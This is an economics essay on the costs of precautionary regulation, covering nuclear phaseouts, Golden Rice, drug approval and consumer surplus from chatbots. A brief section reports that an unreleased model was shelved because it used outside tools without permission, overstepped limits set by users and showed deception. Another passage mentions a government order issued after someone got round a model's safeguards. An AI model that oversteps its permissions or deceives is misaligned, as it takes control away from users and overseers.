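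Fuel prices, demand and the amount of wind and solar power in Germany changed in the same years as the closures, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not have isolated the closures' effect. The researchers instead trained a machine-learning model on hourly data, including demand, weather, fuel prices and the characteristics of each power plant. They used it to predict how much electricity every plant would have produced each hour with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports made up most of the difference.

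Jarvis and his colleagues put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of that came from early deaths caused by air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store, but even the largest estimates of those benefits were far below $12 billion.

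The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, gives a lower estimate of the cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. emLab, the environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says the effects lasted through 2019 even after allowing for the extra investment in renewables. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly data and found that the closures led to more avoidable carbon emissions.

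The size of the loss depends on the alternative. In the "no phase-out" scenario, the reactors keep running. But a German government had agreed around 2000 to close them all by 2022, and the Merkel government had extended the lives of the newest ones shortly before the accident. Compared with the older plan, the 2011 decision cost less, because some of the reactors would have closed within a few years anyway. The conclusion would also weaken if a severe accident were more likely than the standard estimates imply, though it would have to be many times more likely to close a gap of billions a year.

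After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan had taken almost all its reactors offline by 2012, and its utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that households used less electricity because of the higher prices, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the number that officials attributed to the evacuation around the plant.

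Their figure covers only the effect of more expensive heating. It leaves out both the pollution from the extra fuel burned and the benefit of the shutdown. Fukushima had just shown that a Japanese plant could be badly unprepared for a large tsunami, so stopping the others for inspection was not obviously a mistake. Most of the loss came from keeping them shut for so long.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is rice genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes infections such as measles more deadly. The inventors published the first version in 2000, but no country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked that approval in 2024.

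In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India's government must have thought approving the rice would cost at least $199 million a year, for about a decade, for the delay to make sense. They also estimated that Indians had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay.

They compare what happened with an India where farmers had grown the rice, and poor families had eaten it, since the early 2000s. In reality, Indians ate ordinary rice, and health workers gave children high-dose vitamin A capsules, which work but have to reach each child every few months.

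The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover objected in 2016 that the crop was not ready. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer replacement came in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers wanted, and in Philippine field trials the new rice yielded less than its conventional equivalent. On this view, regulators could not have delayed the crop, because no usable version existed yet.

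Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blamed regulation in a 2010 article in *Nature*. Breeders need field trials to find the best plants, and the rules for genetically modified crops made each trial slow and expensive. Opponents also destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013. Both accounts can be partly right, because strict rules slow breeding as well as final approval. But the figure of 1.4 million rests on the assumptions that the rice was available from the start and that people would have accepted it. The part that regulation caused is smaller, and nobody has measured it well.

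### Delayed medicines

The United States tightened its law on new medicines in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. Manufacturers already had to show that a drug was safe. The new law also required them to prove that it worked, and a drug could no longer go on sale automatically if the FDA raised no objection in time. Requiring proof of effectiveness in the 1940s would have kept doctors from prescribing DES to prevent miscarriage.

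In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious estimate of what the 1962 law had cost. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the market to estimate that the old rate would have continued without the law. He found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs. He calculated that the net loss to consumers was comparable to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines. Patients used older drugs or, where there were none, went untreated.

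Peltzman's argument was weak in assuming that the old rate would have continued. Drug companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more careful under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. The British decline suggests that much of the American one would have happened anyway, but the difference between them is still consistent with the law having a substantial effect.

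Other critics pointed to the "drug lag", the years Americans waited for drugs already on sale in Europe. The pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved thousands of American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that practolol damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type prevented deaths after heart attacks, so the delay probably led to deaths, but it also spared American patients the harm from practolol. An estimate that counts only the successful drugs will overstate the harm from delay.

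The most useful later study estimates both the benefits and the harms of faster drug approval. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients had gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they counted all the damage from drugs that companies submitted in those years and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life. In the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines had more safety problems later, so the faster decisions brought some added risk. Philipson's study compared faster review with slower review, so it does not show that patients would gain from having no review at all.

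### Replacements and the size of the loss

The table compares the main cases. Its figures are in different units and some are disputed, so it can show only a rough pattern.

| Restriction | What people used instead | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride limit, US | The same plastic, made in better-sealed equipment | About a quarter of the $1 billion forecast |
| Saccharin warning, US | Saccharin, which stayed on sale, and newer sweeteners | Probably small |
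| Slow approval of food irradiation, US | Ordinary hygiene | At most $50 million a year for a tenth of poultry |
| Reactor closures, Germany | Coal power and imports | €3 billion to €8 billion a year |
| Reactor shutdown, Japan | Imported fossil fuels, at higher prices | At least 1,280 deaths in four years |
| Delay to Golden Rice, India | Ordinary rice and vitamin A capsules | 1.4 million years of life, disputed |
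| Stricter drug approval, US | Older drugs or no treatment | Equal to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines, disputed |

The loss was small where people kept the product or had a good replacement, and large where the replacement was worse or missing. Seven cases cannot establish a rule, particularly since economists tend to study restrictions they already suspect of causing large losses. The losses may also have differed because some products mattered more than others. German reactors supplied a quarter of a large country's electricity, while saccharin was a sweetener, so the losses would have differed greatly even if the replacements had been equally good.

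Germany's nuclear closures were also a case of regrettable substitution. Coal power was available within the hour and served electricity users just as well, but its air pollution caused deaths that made up most of the loss. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* notes that a country that gives up a low-carbon source of energy often uses a higher-carbon one instead.

Having more time to find a substitute helped less than one might hope. Goodrich solved the vinyl chloride problem in a year or two because the law still let it sell safer PVC. German coal plants were still replacing much of the lost nuclear power eight years after the first reactors closed, although the country had more than doubled its renewable capacity by 2017. The new wind and solar power could have displaced coal if the reactors had stayed open.

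The drug studies are probably the closest comparison for AI, because they examine delays to new products whose value nobody knew in advance. They also show how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Grabowski and his colleagues needed a second country with looser rules to separate the law's effect from a general decline, and a worldwide limit on AI would leave no such country for comparison.

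### Why the losers are hard to see

The workers in Louisville died of a disease so rare that their doctors could trace it to the plant. The Germans who died early because of the reactor closures had heart and lung diseases that kill many people every year. Jarvis and his colleagues can estimate how many of these deaths the closures caused, but no one can say which ones. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. The economists suggest that people overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident and that air pollution is less noticeable.

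The people who would have been saved by a medicine or crop that never reached the market are even harder to identify. To name one, you would have to know that the product would have worked, that this person would have received it, and that they would otherwise have died. People who argue that delays to self-driving cars cause deaths have the same difficulty.

The European Environment Agency has argued that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and fall later. That is true of compliance costs. A PVC manufacturer knows exactly what its new equipment cost and can complain to a minister, whereas a worker who gets cancer 20 years later may never learn the cause. But forgone benefits are also a cost of prevention, and they are hard to trace, as the slow harms are. Politicians are therefore likely to hear too much about the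 costs to firms and too little about the benefits the public has lost.

Officials have reason to focus more on the harm they allow than on the benefits they delay. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up approval of thalidomide, received a medal from President Kennedy. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA for failing to approve a drug.

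Delays in drug approval drew protest when the people who were waiting could identify themselves. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They had a diagnosis, knew which drugs companies were testing, and expected to die before the reviews were over. The agency did speed up its approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Italians who lost access to ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023 also knew what they were missing, because they had already used it, but someone whom a delayed AI model might have helped would have no way of knowing that.

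## What could stand in for AI if it were restricted

Whether anything can replace AI depends on how much of it a restriction removes. If governments banned all machine learning, banks and hospitals would have to go back to clerks and hand-written rules. But if a regulator delayed one company's newest chatbot, most of its users could switch to a rival's right away. The claim that AI has no substitute is therefore much stronger for a ban than for a delay, and the 2026 proposals for slowing AI were mostly closer to a delay.

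### AI as a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is usually defined as one that is widely used, keeps improving and leads its users to invent further things. This definition comes from *General purpose technologies*, a 1995 article by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Much of the benefit arrives late because users need time to invent things. CEPA makes this point about early steam engines, which were inefficient and became clearly valuable only after people had built factories and railways around them.

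AI has kept improving. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They found that the typical new model's score on a combined benchmark index rose from about 0.1 in late 2022 to more than 0.4 three years later. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or roughly $280 billion in all.

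The evidence that AI prompts its users to invent things is weaker. Demirer and his co-authors write in the 2026 journal version of their study that the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" outside a few industries (quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*). The economist Raghuram Rajan complained in Mint that his bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a problem with a transfer, although AI was already solving open questions in mathematics. AI is probably a general-purpose technology, but it is at an early stage, and most of the inventions that would make it hard to give up do not exist yet.

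Even railways had substitutes. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 that moving American farm goods by water and wagon instead of by rail would have cost less than 3 per cent of national output in 1890. His critics fairly objected that he had left out the industries that railways helped to create, and the same objection applies to AI.

The label "general-purpose" also applies to a whole technology. If one generating company had closed, its customers would have bought electricity from another, and electric power would still have been general-purpose.

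### Without machine learning or language models

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and fraud checks on card purchases all use it. Without it, people and ordinary software would have to do the work. A card company could block every foreign purchase above a set sum and have staff telephone the customer, but it would miss more fraud and annoy more honest travellers. Nobody could afford to have people check all the world's email for spam. The premise that nothing replaces AI is nearly true for these uses, and it would become truer if people lost the skills to do the work themselves.

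A ban on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, would leave all of those older tools in place, and what users lost would vary a good deal by task. For translation, the loss would be the difference in quality between a language model and the free translation software that was in wide use years before chatbots. Because that software exists, a human translator is the wrong comparison, even though the price gap is large. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, people who used OpenRouter for translation paid an average of $0.17 per million tokens of input. Tokens are fragments of text, and a million of them make roughly 750,000 English words. If output cost three times as much as input, translating a text of that length would cost less than a dollar, whereas a translator who charged 10 cents a word would ask $75,000.

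Programmers would lose more, since programming accounted for nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter and no older tool writes whole programs from a description. They would still have the search engines, code libraries and colleagues they relied on until late 2022.

Bill Anderson-Samways, writing in 2022 for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, argued that the economic gains from AI depend on how general it is. Systems built for one task might do little for growth, partly because the quality of services such as teaching depends on how much time people spend on them. He thought that only an AI able to do every human task would escape this limit, and that such a system would be extremely dangerous. If he is right, the case for precaution is strongest for the systems that are hardest to replace.

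### Without the newest models

If governments allowed models only up to last year's level of capability, most users would notice little at first, because most do not use the strongest models. In December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, while the best available scored above 0.7. The models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.37 for trivia questions and 0.32 for translation.

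However, buyers move to new models quickly. The ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of the traffic, and none of them had been on sale in February. This may not show that last year's models would be inadequate, because several successful newcomers, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, were fast, cheap and well below the frontier. A limit on capability would still let companies release models like these, but a freeze on all new models would not.

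When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one as use of the new model rose. Users evidently wanted both for the same jobs. We can't infer from the switch how much better they thought the new model was, since Anthropic's new versions usually cost about the same as the old, and even a small improvement is worth switching for at the same price. After the next release, Claude 4 Sonnet, many developers kept using 3.7.

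Last year's capability also gets cheaper. By the same study's estimate, the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Other estimates show slower declines. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* puts the fall for GPT-4's level of capability at about 90 per cent in the first 16 months, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices in general fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The thousandfold figure is probably high, because it uses the cheapest model with a given benchmark score, and that model may do worse at real work. All three estimates still imply that a user held to last year's capability would soon pay far less for it, which partly makes up for the limit.

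That would not last indefinitely under a long limit. Developers make some cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. With no stronger models to imitate, they would lose one source of improvement. The average price that developers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 while the models they used got better, so buyers were spending the savings on quality, which they could do under a limit only up to the permitted level.

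### Without one company's model

If only one company's model disappears, its users can switch to one of its many rivals, which have been gaining ground. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard measure of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. A market of two equal firms would score 5,000, and one of five equal firms would score 2,000.

Studies suggest that buyers do not treat rival models as interchangeable. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users from Claude's previous version and had no obvious effect on the competing models DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use without taking users from other models. Coding applications such as Cline used several companies' models at once, which suggests that each was better at some things.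 OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing a setting, and Fradkin had no data on people who use ChatGPT directly.

The later study by Demirer, Fradkin and their co-authors also covers firms on Microsoft's cloud service. More than half of these firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest did over 90 per cent of their work with one. A typical firm, then, has access to rival models but has not tried them.

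Users' responses to price suggest the same thing. When several companies host the identical model, a 10 per cent lower price brings a host about 11 per cent more use, which is a surprisingly weak response for an identical product. Across different models, *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But better models cost more, so this second figure mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. Neither figure measures what users would do if their model were no longer available.

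The obstacles to switching models are mostly practical. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists stored conversations, tools that a firm has configured and given permissions to, and tests written around one model's behavior. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier that will sign a contract and answer for how it handles data. These obstacles slow a switch but do not prevent it. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

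DeepSeek is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. No company or government can withdraw such models after release, so it matters how far they trail the best closed ones. Mint's columnist puts Chinese models, many of them open-weight, a few months behind the American leaders. In early July 2026 the best open-weight model was about five points below the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index, a later version of the benchmark index that Demirer and his colleagues used. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57 and ranked third overall, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

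Kimi K3 was still an imperfect replacement. It produced text at less than half the speed of Fable 5, and within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them. If a large American model disappeared, its rivals might well have the same trouble. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of extracting training data from Claude, which Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied. Taboga also explains why a benchmark score can overstate the ability of a model that learned by imitation. Such a model learns its teacher's answers without learning to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in a task of 100 steps.

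Developers are increasingly using alternatives to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 62 per cent in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. But the closed models' traffic nearly tripled over those months, so much of the growth elsewhere was new use, and OpenRouter attracts the customers most willing to shop around.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

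On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model to date. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a related model with a restricted list of users. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched off both models worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

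Anthropic's other models kept running. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, software that called Fable 5 that evening received an error message directing it to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards were already passing questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to that model. Opus 4.8 was ready as a substitute within hours and cost half as much per token as Fable 5.

It is harder to find out what users did next, because press accounts describe their reactions but don't give figures for how many moved to Opus 4.8 or to a rival. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that Fable 5 returned after 19 days with a stricter filter that sometimes blocked harmless coding work. Developers complained about the filter and a temporary cap on use, so some of them clearly thought Opus 4.8 was a worse tool. But in a joke that spread among users, Fable 5 warned that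 anyone who used it like Opus would get Opus's results at a higher price. Anthropic itself soon restricted the returned model. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that from 8 July subscribers would have to buy separate credits to use it.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt a business around it. The suspension is therefore a reasonable test of what people lose when a new model arrives a few weeks late, but a poor test of what they would lose if an established one were withdrawn.

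### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that in internal tests the unreleased model completed complex tasks better but was worse at staying within limits users had set. It sometimes turned to outside tools without permission, and OpenAI also found problems with deception.

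Users had never had the model, so they had no habit of using it to give up. They kept GPT-6 Astra, and almost immediately, on 29 September, OpenAI also released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) and Digital Trends both compared it with GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's figures, Sol matched Astra on one programming test at about a fifth of the cost. Astra still did better on a test of scientific work, but it cost $23.80 a task against Sol's $5.47.

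These comparisons are between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had already released. Nobody outside the company can measure how much better GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, so the benefit users gave up is unknown. It was probably small for most users and larger for the few whose work GPT-6 Astra could not yet do. Sol was also a little less safe than GPT-6 Astra. In a stress test of how models behave when operating a computer, Sol failed 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

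### When rivals fill the gap

Holding back one AI model sacrifices little benefit when close substitutes are available, but rivals can supply its dangerous abilities as well as its useful ones. If they do, holding it back prevents little harm.

Anthropic used this argument against the Fable 5 order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the ability at issue, finding flaws in a given body of code, was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the claim covers only the demonstration it had reviewed. If the claim is correct, the suspension did little to protect anyone, but the case that customers lost much is also weaker, at least for that kind of work.

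Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose a model is worth 100 a year to its users, the harm would be 200 if the hazard is real, and complying with a restriction costs 3. With no rivals, holding the model back costs 103 and does more good than harm on average only if the probability of the hazard is above about 52 per cent. If rivals can supply 95 per cent of the value, the cost falls to 8.

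| Share of the dangerous ability that rivals supply | Harm prevented | Probability needed to justify the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 10 | 80 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 160 | 5 per cent |

A restriction on one model is easiest to justify when other models can provide its benefits without its dangers. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been such a case. The problem was its tendency to overstep its instructions, and customers who used GPT-6 Astra instead avoided that fault. If Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 order was closer to the table's top row, because anyone looking for flaws in code could have used another company's model.

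Rivals may also take longer to replace a withheld model than their past record suggests. If Moonshot and others have kept close to the frontier partly by copying released models, they could not do the same with a model that was never released. But laboratories with the money and skill to reach the same level on their own would still do so.

A rule that restricted every developer at once would remove this weakness, but it would also remove the rival models that users could otherwise switch to with little loss. Users would have to rely on the strongest models still permitted, and how much they lost would depend on how far those models fell short of the restricted ones.

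## Measuring what consumers gain from AI

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so sales figures capture very little of what they would lose under a restriction. Economists have tried to measure that loss by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. Their estimate for the United States reached $183 billion a year in July 2026. Most rules would take away only a small part of that value, though opponents of regulation can quote the full figure as the cost of precaution.

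### Free products and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians count each product at its price, so a free product adds nothing directly. Suppose a family cancels a $60 reference subscription because a free chatbot answers its questions better. GDP falls by $60, although the family is better off. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) give real cases in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, such as people who stopped buying CDs and encyclopaedias once they had free music services and Wikipedia. They also note that the information sector's official share of GDP was 4 to 5 per cent in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier.

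Economists call the missing benefit consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. When a product is free, all of its value to the user is surplus.

Officials can easily overlook a surplus that is spread thinly, because hardly anyone writes to a minister over a small benefit. Yet a benefit of $10 a month to each of 100 million people comes to $12 billion a year.

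### Paying people to stop

Economists usually estimate surplus from how sales change with price, which they cannot do when the price is always zero. In 2016 and 2017 Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers instead had a representative sample of American Facebook users choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for money. They randomly assigned each person a sum from $1 to $1,000, so the groups offered different sums were otherwise comparable.

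To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to pick one participant in every 200 and carry out that person's choice. They paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for the month. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Users Want to Be Paid a Lot to Quit* (2018) contrasts this design with surveys that ask people to name a sum.

The share of people who refuse the money falls as the sum rises, and plotting that share against the sum gives a demand curve. The median value is the sum that half of users would refuse. For Facebook it was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The margins of error were $32 to $72 in 2016 and $27 to $52 in 2017, so the researchers could not tell whether Facebook had become less valuable.

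The mean value is the area under the whole curve, and it can differ greatly from the median. If 90 out of 100 users would give up a product for $5 and the other 10 would want $300, the median is $5 and the mean is $34.50. Only the mean gives the total value when multiplied by the number of users.

*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a blog post by an economist, describes a second design, which the same researchers tried on students in the Netherlands. Each student named the smallest payment they would accept to go without their smartphone cameras for a month. The researchers then drew a price at random, and a student who had asked for more than that price kept the cameras and got nothing. Asking for more could not raise the price, so students had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers sealed the cameras of some of the others with signed tape that broke if peeled off.

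### The estimates for generative AI

Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video on request. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that it gave Americans a consumer surplus of about $97 billion a year. They multiplied the number of regular users by the average value of a month's access and by 12 months:

82.3 million × $98 × 12 = $96.8 billion

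Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024. Collis's lecture slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, include the answers on which the $98 figure is based.

| Payment offered for one month | Users who would rather keep AI |
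|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9 per cent |
| $3 | 50.6 per cent |
| $7 | 46.5 per cent |
| $20 | 42.1 per cent |
| $55 | 28.4 per cent |
| $150 | 27.5 per cent |
| $400 | 12.2 per cent |

The area under the straight lines joining these points, up to $400, is $98, assuming everyone would keep AI if offered nothing.

The research group has since repeated the survey. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) puts the surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. It dates the $98 average to July 2025, whereas Collis's slides date it to the end of 2024. Because the average is the same, the increase from $97 billion to $116 billion comes entirely from a larger count of users, 98.8 million instead of 82.3 million. By March 2026 there were 115 million users, and the average value per user had risen to $124.50. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)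 also gives the $172 billion figure, but it puts the growth over a year at 54 per cent, compared with almost 50 per cent in the paper.

Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the series, puts the newest estimate at $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly. New users may value chatbots less than early adopters do, and a small change between two surveys may be chance. Still, developers released stronger models in those months with no visible effect on how much the average user valued the tools.

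These totals leave out some people and uses. The user count covers only adults aged 18 to 64, and the question concerns tools like ChatGPT and Gemini, so people may not have thought of the AI inside search engines or customer service. The blog post compares the $97 billion with the output of the American film and music industry, $119 billion in 2024, but warns that the comparison may not be sensible. Output measures what people pay, so it excludes the surplus that film audiences get on top of the ticket price. Everyday goods such as bread and tap water also have enormous surpluses that go unmeasured.

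### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, provides the best evidence on consumer use. Software sorted one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations, so that none of the researchers read anyone's messages. The sample covers OpenAI's free and paid consumer plans but not its business plans.

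By July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Messages unrelated to work made up 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 and 73 per cent a year later, even though the number of work messages more than tripled. Economic studies of AI mostly concern paid work, so they miss most consumer use.

Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 per cent. The programming share was far smaller than among the software developers on OpenRouter. Some of these uses have better substitutes than others. Chatterji and his co-authors consider information-seeking a very close substitute for web search, so a user without a chatbot could search instead. About a tenth of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. A human tutor could do this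 too, but many families could not afford one.

The March 2026 survey found a similar ranking of uses, with 83 per cent of users seeking information, 55 per cent wanting practical guidance and 54 per cent using the tools for writing. People who sought information or technical help were noticeably less willing to give the tools up, even after the researchers allowed for how often they used them. Using the tools for writing made no clear difference to people's willingness to give them up. This suggests that the tools are harder to replace for finding information than they look. People who use them this way may value being spared the work of reading through search results.

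### Being paid to stop and paying to continue

The surveys measure willingness to accept, the smallest sum for which someone would give up a product. This is usually higher than willingness to pay, the most they would spend to keep it. Someone with $30 to spare cannot pay $100 for a chatbot, but can easily refuse $100 to give it up. The gap can be very large for free digital products. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, citing work by Cass Sunstein, suggest that people used to getting something free may name a low price in protest when asked to pay for it.

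Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that people already have these tools, and that compensation is the proper measure of losing something you have. This is a good answer for a ban on existing chatbots, but a weaker one for a model nobody has used yet, because a delay takes away nothing its future users already have. The amount they would pay to get the model is probably a better measure of the benefit they forgo, and would give a smaller estimate.

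Researchers can also use real money to measure what people would pay for a product. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then chose one assistant at random. Participants who bid at least the researchers' cost of providing it got access at that cost, and those who bid less got nothing. The bid did not affect the price, so participants had nothing to gain by lying. The bids measure the loss of one product rather than of the whole technology, because participants could still use every other chatbot.

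### Answers without consequences

The Facebook researchers enforced some of their participants' choices, but the 2026 paper on AI relied on what people said they would do, which it lists as a limitation. Economists usually worry that people exaggerate when no money changes hands, but the evidence is mixed. *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, a study of shoppers' choices about oranges, tabulates earlier food experiments. When the choices were hypothetical, people exaggerated what they would pay for features of tomatoes and ham sandwiches, but an experiment on beef found no such bias.

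Hypothetical questions understated how much people value Facebook. Collis reports that values from experiments with real payment were 3.5 times as high, perhaps because people find it easier to say they would quit for $20 than to do it. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions that paid people to close their accounts for periods from a day to a year. Users wanted more than $1,000 on average for the full year, according to Tufts Now's *Cost to Walk Away from Facebook for a Year?* (2018).

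The way researchers ask people to value a service can affect the answer more than which service they ask about. In a hypothetical survey in 2017, the median American internet user wanted $322 to give up all social media for a year. In the same year, Facebook users who could actually be paid wanted $38 to give up Facebook alone for one month, or $453 for 12 such months. The samples were different, but it's odd for one platform to be worth more than all of them together.

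If the survey answers about AI were also 3.5 times too low, the $172 billion would be about $600 billion. But people may underestimate how much giving up Facebook would make them lose touch with friends until they try it, and few people would lose touch with anyone by giving up a chatbot. The 2026 paper argues that any bias probably affects every survey equally, so changes over time are more reliable than levels. That helps with tracking growth in the surplus, but a regulator comparing a loss with a harm needs the level.

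### One chatbot or all of them

The 2026 paper describes its question as being about giving up "all AI tools", but the wording in the questionnaire at the back is "any AI tool". Most respondents probably understood that they would lose every chatbot for the month. Someone who thought they would lose only ChatGPT would have asked for less compensation, since they could have used Gemini.

A similar difference appears in the older research. In 2017 the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. Nobody would ask for that much to lose one and switch to another. Facebook users who also used Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook less, which suggests these services partly replaced it.

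In the March 2026 survey, people's answers did not clearly depend on whether they mainly used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or on how many tools they used. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors take this as a possible hint that the average user could easily swap one tool for another. The $124.50 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an average user would lose if every chatbot disappeared, but far too high for the loss of just one, because users could switch to a rival.

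### A few heavy users

In March 2026, users valued a month of access to chatbots at a mean of $124.50 and a median of $11.40. For July 2025, the paper reports a mean of $98 and two different medians, $3.40 and $2.27. By either median, half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for $3.40 or less.

By the straight-line calculation from the answers in Collis's slides, the 27.5 per cent of users who would refuse $150 account for about $91 of the $98, or 93 per cent. The other 72.5 per cent account for only $7, so on these figures most of the 82 million Americans who share the $97 billion surplus get very little.

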